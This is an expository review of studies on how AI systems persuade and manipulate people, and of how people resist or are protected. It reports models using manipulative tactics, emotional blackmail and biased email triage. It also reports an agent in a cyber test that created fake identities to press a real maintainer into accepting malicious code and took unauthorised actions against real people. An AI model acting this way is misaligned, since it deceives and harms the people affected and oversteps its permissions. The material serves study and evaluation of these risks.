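The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

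The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they would argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

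| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems moved people by roughly 13 points. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters.

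The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

An agent usually needs people to act as well as agree. In the last experiment, AI systems and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That is a large effect on behaviour, but in all four experiments the researchers had told the AI to persuade. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a customer who loses patience can leave the conversation.

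Google DeepMind's experiments found a less uniform effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

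On policy and investment, both versions of the model changed beliefs significantly more often than the cards did. On supplements, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

Actions were harder to influence than beliefs. The model made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on whether they donated part of their bonus. It got more people to stake money on an investment plan, but not to consult an adviser about it. On supplements, it changed neither of the two actions the researchers measured. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a finding about one topic in one country may not apply to another topic or country.

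The cards are a weak baseline, since talking to anything may hold people's attention better than reading. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the strong results on investment. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole conversation, including any honest explanation the model gave.

### What models do when they have only a goal

Gemini also sometimes appeared to use manipulative tactics when researchers gave it a goal without asking for such tactics. In the policy conversations, a second model checked the replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 8.8% of these replies, compared with 30.3% when the researchers had asked for such tactics.

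The 8.8% result shows that a goal can be enough to produce some manipulation, even when the agent is told not to deceive. But that goal was to change someone's mind. Like the Berkeley highway test, the experiment therefore does not show that an agent with some other goal would start trying to change people's beliefs.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more influence. On policy, the two versions of the model influenced people about equally, despite the large difference in their tactics. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and raising doubts about a person's surroundings were correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

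In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) look more closely at how a goal changes the choice of tactics, but with simulated people. They wrote 1,000 situations in which someone asks an assistant for advice or support, and had 13 models play the assistant for four turns each. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics and estimated how well the user had kept their independent judgement.

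The researchers then gave two of the models extra instructions, either to reach a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or prolonging the conversation, or to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. When instructed to reach an outcome, DeepSeek-V3.2 did more to make the user dependent (up 0.70 points) and used more emotional blackmail (up 0.36), and the simulated user's independence fell. It also fabricated less (down 0.47). With the instruction to be objective, dependence fell by 1.41 points and emotional blackmail by 1.03.

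So with the goal, the assistant relied less on false information and more on emotional pressure. Only part of that shift can be due to the goal, because fabrication also fell by 0.60 when the assistant was instructed to be objective. With GPT-5.4, by contrast, neither kind of instruction had much effect on the simulated user's independence. Yue and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, but they didn't test that explanation. The judge also read the assistant's private reasoning, so the scores partly reflect tactics that the user never saw.

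### Stated and built-in incentives

In the laptop example, the agent misleads the buyer because it gets 5 points for a sale. Would it mislead more if a sale earned it 50? Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested questions like this on six models in 13,590 runs of six tasks. Other AI models or fixed scripts played everyone the agent dealt with, so no humans took part.

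In the sales task, the agent answers five set questions from a scripted buyer, and the software checks the answers against a list of the product's real features and defects. In some runs the agent is told that nobody is tracking performance, in others that each sale earns 10 points, and in others that each sale earns 100 points and is the main measure of success. Zaman and colleagues summarise how manipulation changes with the incentive as a slope, where 0 means no change. The average size of the slope was 0.010, so the promise of points made almost no difference.

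In the bargaining task, the incentive was part of the rules. Two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the value that each claims to place on them. If the true values are 1 and 100, the agent with the lower value gets about 1 token by being honest and 50 by also claiming 100. The researchers varied the penalty for misstating a value. With a penalty of 0, lying is profitable. At 80, it roughly breaks even in the most unequal cases. At 250, the penalty exceeds the 100 tokens available, so lying can never be profitable.

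The slope here averaged 0.250. At the highest penalty, the five models that reason before they answer almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, lied about as often as before, apparently because it didn't work out what the penalty meant.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive has no effect unless it changes the reward structure, but their own results don't quite support that. They count a committee task, where the agent has a private tie to one candidate, among the built-in incentives, and its slope was 0.181. But the agent only read in its instructions that it would earn points if its candidate did well, and no payoff changed. In a task about sorting email, where the incentive was also just a sentence, the average slope was 0.079, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had slopes of about 0.2. The researchers warn that slopes from different tasks are not directly comparable.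 A safer reading is that repeating a goal the agent already has often adds little, while changing the consequences of lying can change behaviour a lot.

Even the built-in penalty was only described to the models in their instructions, so the experiment shows how finished models respond to payoffs they read about. Training on a reward changes the model itself, and Williams and colleagues found that it could make an assistant manipulative within a few rounds. The sales task therefore doesn't show that training an agent on its sales would be safe.

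The agent's situation often mattered more than the size of its incentive. In the sales task, product quality had a slope of 0.087, compared with 0.010 for the promised points. This fits the laptop example, because an honest answer loses the sale only when the product is bad. The result could also come from carelessness rather than strategy, since a product with more defects gives the agent more to leave out.

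The email task shows how an agent can influence someone without arguing. The agent sorted a manager's inbox under a hidden instruction to play down one topic, such as billing complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 handled those messages normally in almost every run. Llama 3.3 70B buried about a fifth of the important ones, even when its instructions said not to let the topic affect its sorting. A manager relying on such an agent would think customers were happier than they were.

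A model's result on one task barely predicted its results on the others. When Zaman and colleagues ranked the models from most to least manipulative, the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The most manipulative model in a debating task was the least manipulative in sales. A company that wants to know whether its negotiating agent misleads people will have to test it on negotiations.

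### Can a model predict whose beliefs will change?

The Berkeley car could plan around a driver because it had an equation that predicted how the driver would respond. To plan in the same way, a conversational agent would need to predict how a conversation will change someone's beliefs. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026).

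In one study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each brought an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, to an assistant based on GPT-4o. In most conditions, the assistant had a hidden aim, which was either harmful (selling something, or making the user more dependent on AI) or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average change, in either direction, was 15.7 points. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief.

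Four language models then read each finished conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the models were better than chance at predicting whose rating would change and in which direction. They were much worse at predicting the size of the change. The best of them, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the actual changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than this no-change prediction. Adding the person's age, personality, values and other details clearly helped only one of the four models.

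A planner has a harder task than these models did, because it must compare replies it hasn't sent yet. The models had read the whole conversation, including the person's responses. On this evidence, an agent could not calculate how its next sentence would affect a particular listener the way the car calculates the effect of turning the wheel. But the four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Shen and colleagues didn't train them for the task. A company with records of millions of sales conversations and their outcomes might be able to train a much better predictor.

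A weak model of the listener may also be good enough. The merging car needed a fairly reliable prediction of the driver's reaction, because a mistake meant a crash. A failed sales pitch may do the agent no harm, so it can be worth trying even when it will probably fail, and the agent can use the customer's answer to try something else. The persuaders in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues were apparently more persuasive because they supplied more information, which doesn't require predicting how a particular person will react. An agent can also learn by trial and error without any model of the listener, as the polarising feed of Kasirzadeh and Evans did.

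Predicting belief change also matters for protecting people from manipulation. Shen and colleagues ran several existing detectors of manipulative language on the same conversations. Only one measure, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.137). A company that screens its agent's messages for manipulative wording may therefore miss many of the conversations that change people's beliefs most.

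### The maintainer who refused

In all these experiments, researchers gave the system a goal that involved another party, or at least put it in a game about dealing with one. In the summer of 2026, an agent with a purely technical goal tried to deceive a real person.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. Thubron reported in August, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, as a way into the system it was supposed to attack. The agent created several false identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. One vouched for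 the code, and another backed up the first. The maintainer rejected it, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

Here the influence was a means to another goal. The agent's task was to get into a network, which in itself had nothing to do with the maintainer or the maintainer's beliefs. But the maintainer could block the agent by rejecting its code, so the agent tried to raise the maintainer's estimate that the code was safe, much as the sales agent keeps up the buyer's $q$. The attempt failed partly because a maintainer loses very little by rejecting a stranger's code, whereas a driver who refuses to brake risks a crash.

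The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The challenge was a hacking test run without safeguards, in a configuration that customers cannot buy, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The agent may also have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by re-creating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Järviniemi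 and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated.

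## Do people learn to resist a system that influences them?

The planner in the Berkeley car is designed on the assumption that a driver reacts to the same manoeuvre in the same way every time. But people learn, and a driver who has seen the car cut in ten times can prepare for the eleventh. Most of the experiments so far lasted only one session, so if people reliably learned to resist such systems, influence would be a smaller problem than those experiments suggest.

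### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share a simulated road with a Stackelberg planner 36 times: 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At each moment the car's reward was

$$r_R = -v_H - 10 \cdot [\text{collision}]$$

where $v_H$ is the human's speed and the bracket equals 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The car therefore earned more by slowing the person down. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and they could see their score throughout. As in the Berkeley highway test, the researchers had built the influence into the objective. They wanted to know whether it would last.

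Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants first practised without autonomous cars until they reached expert-level scores, so that the researchers would not mistake improved driving skill for resistance.

The car's influence weakened in both groups. Online participants passed it significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The increase was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248). People had rarely yielded at the roundabout to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. In the simulator, drivers made significantly more progress by the end in all three settings, including the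 roundabout (p < 0.001).

The study had no comparison car designed to drive without influencing people, so some of the change could come from people getting used to sharing the road with any car. The effect is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

In the merging table, merging is worthwhile for the car only if the driver is more than about 77% likely to brake. A car that could learn to predict that a driver will hold speed would therefore wait, and the driver would keep a payoff of 0 instead of −1. The planner in the study could not learn this because its model of the driver was fixed, so it kept making the same move and predicting the same reply.

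Drivers can lose a lot by holding speed to teach a merging car to wait. A crash loses the driver 9 points more than braking does, and each later encounter in which the car waits saves only 1. Participants found a way to lose less. Once they could tell what the car was about to do, they changed lanes and passed it on the other side, a move the table leaves out.

### Keeping people unsure

Sagheb and colleagues concluded that the car had lost its influence because it had become predictable. They proposed three ways to make it less so:

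- **Noise.** The car adds small random changes to its steering and speed, within limits meant to prevent collisions.
- **Varied states.** The car earns extra reward for following a path unlike its earlier ones.
- **Uncertain aims.** The car earns extra reward for leaving the person unsure what it is trying to do.

For the last of these, the researchers suppose that the person holds a belief $b$ about whether the robot cares about avoiding a collision, and updates it after each encounter. The robot's objective for encounter $i$ becomes

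$$\sum_{t} r_R(s^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + \lambda\, H(b^{i+1})$$

where the sum is the ordinary reward and $H(b^{i+1})$ is the entropy of the person's belief when the next encounter begins. The Berkeley car that probed drivers earned reward for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. This robot earns reward for increasing the driver's uncertainty about the robot.

Adding one possibility to the merging table shows why this works. Suppose the driver thinks there is a probability $g$ that the merging car will back off at the last moment if the driver holds speed. Holding speed is then worth $-10(1 - g)$ to the driver, and braking is worth $-1$, so the driver holds speed only if $g$ is above 0.9. A car that always backs off keeps its influence as long as drivers think there is more than a one in ten chance that it won't, and loses it once they learn that it always does.

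A robot that has to influence the same person repeatedly can gain by managing what that person believes about it. Managing beliefs served no purpose in the earlier planners, which modeled the driver as already anticipating the robot's plan. Designers usually try to make a robot's intentions clear, and Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal does the opposite and may mislead people.

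In simulation, each version of the car interacted with five kinds of artificial driver, two of which imitated the real participants' early and late behaviour. The car with uncertain aims slowed every kind of driver significantly more than the original planner or the noisy one did.

They then tested the idea with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower, while a drone flew across their path. Its basic objective covered only its own speed and avoiding collisions, so it gained when people let it go first. Each person crossed paths with the drone 25 times when it used the original planner and 25 times when the planner also had the uncertainty term. With the original planner, the drone always gave way when the person came within a certain distance. With the uncertainty term, it switched at random between giving way early and late.

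The original drone spent significantly more time reversing to let people through than the unpredictable drone did (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). This shows that the unpredictable drone had more influence overall, but is weaker evidence that this influence lasted better. The original drone reversed more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.09). Part of the difference between the drones may come from the crossings in which the unpredictable drone gave way late.

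### A planner that expects people to learn

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) treats the uncertainty term as a shortcut for a more general approach. The robot plans with two unknowns, the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and how that strategy changes in response to the robot. For example, a driver whom the car has cut off several times may become more wary or more aggressive. The robot estimates both unknowns from what the person does and chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one.

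The paper reports the earlier driving and drone studies again and adds a new one. Twenty people with driving experience each had 180 encounters with three cars, meeting each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the original planner, one used that planner with added noise, and one used the new framework. As in 2022, the objective of all three was to slow the person down without a collision.

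People made significantly less progress against the new planner than against either of the others, in both settings (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Over the 30 encounters, they found ways round the original car and the noisy one, so randomness alone was not enough to preserve the car's influence. The new car was still crossing the intersection ahead of them at the end, and it had fewer collisions there than the other two.

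Participants also rated the new car as harder to predict than the other two, although its objective did not reward unpredictability. In the original merge, an objective and a model of the driver's response were enough for the car to influence the driver. Here, modelling how the driver learns and planning over many encounters apparently produced behaviour that was also hard to learn from. The objective still rewarded slowing people down, so the study does not show that a car rewarded only for its own journey would do the same. The participants were mostly young men who had played racing games, and Sagheb and colleagues tested the method with only one person at a time.

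### Drivers who bully a cautious car

People can also learn to exploit a machine that tries not to influence anyone. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied this with an online game in which a person and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned up to 13 cents in each, losing a cent for every two seconds they took.

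For 18 participants, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it. Most of them discovered this and took advantage of it. For another 37, the car was cautious until the person forced it off the bridge. It then punished them in the next round. If the person respected its right of way after that, the car went back to being cautious.

The punishment was meant to be safe and to cost the car as little as possible. Write $\pi_A$ for the car's policy, $M(\pi_A)$ for the driver's best reply, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ for what the car and the driver earn. The car solves

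$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a cap on the driver's earnings. Without a cap this is an ordinary Stackelberg game, and the car's best policy is to take the bridge first every time, whoever has right of way. The harshest possible punishment would be to block the bridge for the whole round. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, which led the car to block the driver for 18 seconds and then cross.

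In the simplified game that the researchers used to compute this policy, crossing first earns a driver about 12 cents and crossing second about 10. Bullying therefore gains about 2 cents in one round and loses at least 8 in the next.

About 15% of each group never bullied the car. Among drivers who bullied it at least once, all 16 in the group with the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 whom the car punished (p = 0.0016). In a survey afterwards, 32% of the group with the cautious car called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the other group.

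The bridge car's influence therefore grew with repetition, whereas the highway car's had faded. Drivers could predict both cars, but correctly predicting the bridge car gave them a reason to yield. They also had to understand why it was blocking them. The car sounded its horn when someone bullied it and throughout any round in which it punished a driver, and the researchers noticed that people didn't understand its behaviour without the horn. The researchers didn't test the horn and the punishment separately, but participants' comments suggest that the punishment mattered more.

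### When a leader gains by being easy to read

A highway car designed to slow people down does better if they can't predict it, but punishing bullies works only if they know what to expect. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examines when being predictable helps a leader. In its model, the leader chooses its actions at random with fixed probabilities, which the follower doesn't know and estimates from the leader's past actions.

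In one of their experiments, an autonomous car and a human driver meet at a T-junction. The payoffs are as follows, with the car's first:

| | Human stops | Human proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

If the car stops with probability *p*, a driver who stops earns 2*p* points on average and one who proceeds earns 1, so stopping is better when *p* is above one half. The car benefits when the driver stops, but it earns its 2 points only when it proceeds. If the driver knew *p* exactly, the car's best policy would be to stop just over half the time.

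Real drivers have to estimate *p*, and a car that stops 60% of the time is easy to misjudge. After five encounters, there is a 32% chance that it has stopped at most twice, and a driver who relies on these counts would then proceed. For a car that stops 90% of the time, the chance is under 1%.

Karabag and colleagues call the leader's loss from such mistakes the inferability gap. For a follower whose reaction changes smoothly with the estimate, they prove that the gap at encounter $k$ is at most

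$$\frac{C\,\nu(x)}{\sqrt{k-1}}, \qquad \nu(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of the leader's action $i$ and $C$ depends on the game and on how sharply the follower reacts. The quantity $\nu(x)$ measures how random the leader is. It is zero for a leader that always does the same thing, so the gap disappears after one encounter. For any other leader, it takes about four times as many encounters to halve the limit on the loss.

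Twenty-four people then drove in a simulator, each meeting two cars with different stopping rates 15 times. The car that stopped 60% of the time did worse than those that stopped 75% or 90% of the time, even though it would have done best if drivers had known its policy. Its average return was negative, so it would have done better by always stopping.

Clarity helps most when the two sides share some interests and meet only a few times. If their interests are almost completely opposed, a leader can choose a policy under which the follower's mistakes do the leader little harm or even help it. The highway car fits this case because its reward fell whenever the driver sped up, so its goals and the driver's were opposed except for avoiding a crash. The designers of a feed or an assistant can apply the same reasoning by asking whether the system would receive more or less reward if its users understood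 exactly what it was doing. If it would receive less, they have a reason to reexamine the objective.

### Users who train their feed

Users of recommender systems can act strategically too. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022) gives examples. Someone enjoys a song on Spotify but doesn't "like" it, because they don't want more songs by the same artist. Someone else avoids watching YouTube with friends whose tastes would affect later recommendations.

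These users have taken over the leader's role. They choose their clicks by anticipating the platform's response, as the merging car chose its move by anticipating the driver's.

Cen and colleagues model the platform and the user as taking turns. A user is truthful if they do whatever is best for them right now, given what the platform is showing. The user trusts the platform if being truthful at every step is also their best long-run strategy. Trust in this sense depends on the user's incentives, so a user who has to think about what each click will lead to does not trust the platform.

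In one of their examples, a user is in the mood for comedies half the time and serious dramas the other half, and dislikes films that mix the two. The platform recommends three films at a time. The user gains ½ for watching a film that suits the mood and loses ½ for watching any other, and the user's payoff is the total divided by three. A platform that assumes each user has a single taste will average the user's honest clicks and recommend mixtures, which the user won't watch, so both sides get nothing.

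If the user instead visits only when they want a comedy, the platform learns to recommend three comedies. The user gets ½ on half of all evenings, an average of ¼, and the platform averages 1.5 views. If the platform adds a button for choosing a mood, then every evening the user gets ½ and the platform gets three views. Honest clicking is now the user's best strategy, and both sides are better off than when the user behaved strategically.

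The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many users behave like this or how well the strategy works. It suggests that resistance can give a platform a commercial reason to treat its users better, because strategic clicks make the data it learns from less reliable. However, Cen and colleagues point out that platforms can instead respond by tracking people more closely to see through the strategy.

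### Do people notice manipulation in a chatbot's replies?

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can resist a chatbot. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that mislead people or pressure them into something. The researchers wrote 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants saw the two replies together and said whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive.

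| What the manipulative reply did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Turned a role-play sexual | 31 |
| Recommended particular products unasked | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed professional | 29 |
| Padded the answer to prolong the conversation | 19 |
| Flattered the user excessively | 17 |
| Hid where its material came from | 15 |

People noticed replies that broke an obvious rule but often missed those that resembled ordinary politeness or thoroughness. Some focused on whether the reply answered the question. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. One participant was touched by a reply that praised someone for stopping their medication, and became worried only after seeing the more responsible version.

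The paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases, or 83%, but also that they recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which is 68%. Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, where users aren't asked about manipulation and have no neutral reply for comparison.

People who recognised a pattern did not always reject it. Participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases, or 18%. Only one of the 31 who noticed the product recommendations preferred them, but about a third of those who recognised flattery still preferred it. Among those who objected, some planned to check other sources or tell the chatbot to stop, while others thought users could do little except stop using it.

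### What it takes to resist

The drivers in the highway study could see the car cutting in, and they saw the result of each attempt within seconds. They could also pass on the other side. They wanted to get down the road as much in the last encounter as in the first, because the car could not change how the game scored them. At the bridge, drivers had no way around, and almost half of those who had bullied the car stopped after being punished once.

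These results suggest that to learn to resist a system's influence, a person has to notice it, keep the goal it interferes with, get quick feedback and have another option. None of the experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so the list is a hypothesis, but it helps identify where people are likely to fail to resist feeds and assistants.

Users have difficulty noticing a feed's influence because they see one selection of posts and not what they would have seen otherwise. A change in their own tastes is even harder to notice, especially if it is as gradual as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. With assistants, half of Shi's participants missed the flattery even with a neutral reply next to it. Knowing that advice comes from a machine may not help much, since it did not weaken the effect of flattery in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

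The second condition fails whenever the influence changes what the person wants. Natural Bob might avoid conspiracy videos to keep them out of his feed, but influenced Bob would use the same skill to get more of them, because strategic clicking serves whatever preferences he has at the time. Similarly, when an assistant's flattery has made someone less willing to repair a relationship, they have less reason to object to advice that gets in the way of repairing it. But other aims survive, so someone who meant to be asleep by midnight can still be annoyed at one in the morning that the feed kept them up.

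How soon people get feedback depends on the kind of influence. A misleading headline disappoints the reader within a minute, and a user discovers that an assistant falsely claimed to have booked a ticket when they try to travel. Advice about a marriage might take months to go wrong. The thumbs ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that a false belief may never produce a result that the person recognises as a failure.

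Most people do have other options, such as closing the app, trying a different assistant or asking a friend. But the influence can make those options less attractive. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering assistant made advice from friends and family less attractive.

Even where most users resist, their resistance may not protect the rest, because a system can learn to target only the users who don't resist. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained did this.

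## Can a car's courtesy penalty become a limit on influence over users?

If we can't rely on people to resist a system's influence, designers can change the objective so that influence earns less reward. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, two years after the Berkeley planner appeared. They added a penalty for the inconvenience that a robot car causes another driver.

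They argue that better planners exposed a gap in the objective, which covered only the car's own safety, progress and comfort. This did no harm while cars treated other drivers as moving obstacles and always gave way. But a planner that predicts how other drivers will respond to the car scores higher on the same objective by cutting them off or inching into an intersection, so whatever the designers left out matters more as planning improves.

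### A price for making someone brake

Sun and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their courteous car looks for the plan that minimises

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_R^{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, and $C_H$ is the human's cost over the planning horizon when the car follows the plan. The baseline $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the human could have had in some alternative situation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the human's loss counts.

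Because of the maximum, the car receives a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but no reward for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory from behavioural economics, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

In the merging table, the driver loses 1 point by braking and would have lost nothing if the robot had not been there. With the courtesy penalty, merging is worth $3 - \lambda$ to the robot and waiting is still worth 0, so the robot merges only if $\lambda$ is below 3. If braking made the driver lose 9 points, the robot would merge only if $\lambda$ were below 1/3. A robot with $\lambda = 1$ therefore merges when braking is a small nuisance and waits when braking is nearly as bad as a crash. The penalty still allows influence when the reward is large enough. If reaching the next lane were worth 30 points instead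 of 3, the same robot would merge in both cases.

In simulation, a larger $\lambda$ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, until the driver behind no longer had to brake. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them. At an intersection, it waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, while the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake.

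The researchers also checked whether human drivers show this kind of courtesy. They used 100 of 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California to learn two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. An extra term should improve the fit to the data used for learning, so the other 53 lane changes were the better test. The version with courtesy planned paths closer to those the drivers took in these 53 cases. People apparently give up some progress for others, so recorded traffic can supply a value for $\lambda$. But Sun and colleagues doubt that cars should simply copy human drivers, and they say the weight remains difficult to set.

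### How the baseline decides who goes first

They try three baselines:

- **The robot is absent.** The human drives as if the robot car were not on the road.
- **The robot is fully helpful.** The robot does whatever lowers the human's cost most.
- **The robot carries on as before.** The robot keeps doing what it was already doing, such as holding its speed, and the human makes the best of it.

When the robot changes lanes or turns left, the baselines all give the same result, because the human keeps going undisturbed. They differ when a human wants to turn right onto a road where the robot is approaching from the left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting lowers the human's reward by 2, braking lowers the robot's reward by 1, and $\lambda$ is 1.

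| Baseline | Human's cost in the baseline | Robot's total cost if it goes first | Robot's total cost if it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Robot fully helpful | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Robot carries on | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Like the simulated car of Sun and colleagues, the robot yields under the first two baselines and goes first under the last. The last baseline assumes the robot carries on with what it was doing, in which case the human has to wait anyway. Going first therefore leaves the human no worse off than the baseline, so the robot is not penalized for it.

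The baseline can affect which plan the car chooses only because the formula takes a maximum. The baseline does not depend on the robot's new plan, so without the maximum it would subtract the same number from the cost of every plan and could not change which one has the lowest cost. With the fully helpful baseline, the maximum never makes a difference, because the human cannot do better than that baseline. The car then behaves as if its designers had added the human's cost, times $\lambda$, to its own. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid that simpler objective because it might make the car too cautious.

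The penalty also led to a manoeuvre that nobody had programmed. In one simulation, something blocked the robot's lane and it had to pass through the lane of an oncoming human, with a third car behind it. With a large $\lambda$ and the fully helpful baseline, the robot backed up to block the third car until the human had gone by. It received no penalty for obstructing that car because the penalty covered only the human.

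*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) extends the idea to every vehicle on a road network. It penalises a car for the travel time it adds for all the others, compared with a simulation without that car. If a shortcut saves the car 60 seconds but delays 200 drivers by one second each, the penalty is 200 seconds times the penalty's weight. The car takes the shortcut only if the weight is below 0.3.

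### Why the formula lets Bob's recommender off

The courtesy formula fails when applied directly to a recommender. Suppose the baseline in Bob's case is a system that does nothing. Over three steps, Bob scores constant conspiracy content at 100 in total and the baseline at 30. By his own scores, the conspiracy content leaves him better off, so the penalty is zero however large $\lambda$ is. The penalty is also zero at every longer horizon.

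The driver's preferences work as a measure of harm because a merging car cannot change how much the driver dislikes braking. When a system changes Bob's preferences, his scores change too, so the penalty has to use preferences that the system did not produce.

Carroll and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2022, in their work on preference shifts. Their method runs as follows:

1. Train a neural network on records of what a platform showed its users and what they picked. The network estimates each user's current preferences and uses the estimate to predict the next pick.
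2. Simulate a new recommender before releasing it. The recommender offers items, the network predicts what the user picks, and the result becomes part of the simulated history. Many repetitions show how preferences would probably develop.
3. Simulate the same user under a "safe" alternative, and penalise the recommender for departing from it.

The users in the records may already have changed under an older recommender, so the software uses their later choices to estimate what they wanted at the start, then simulates the alternative from that estimate.

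A safe shift is a change in preferences that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all, which the researchers call very crude because people's preferences change anyway. The other is the natural shift, which would ideally be how someone's preferences would develop if they could examine all available content and fully control that development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers instead use the shift that occurs under a recommender that chooses content at random.

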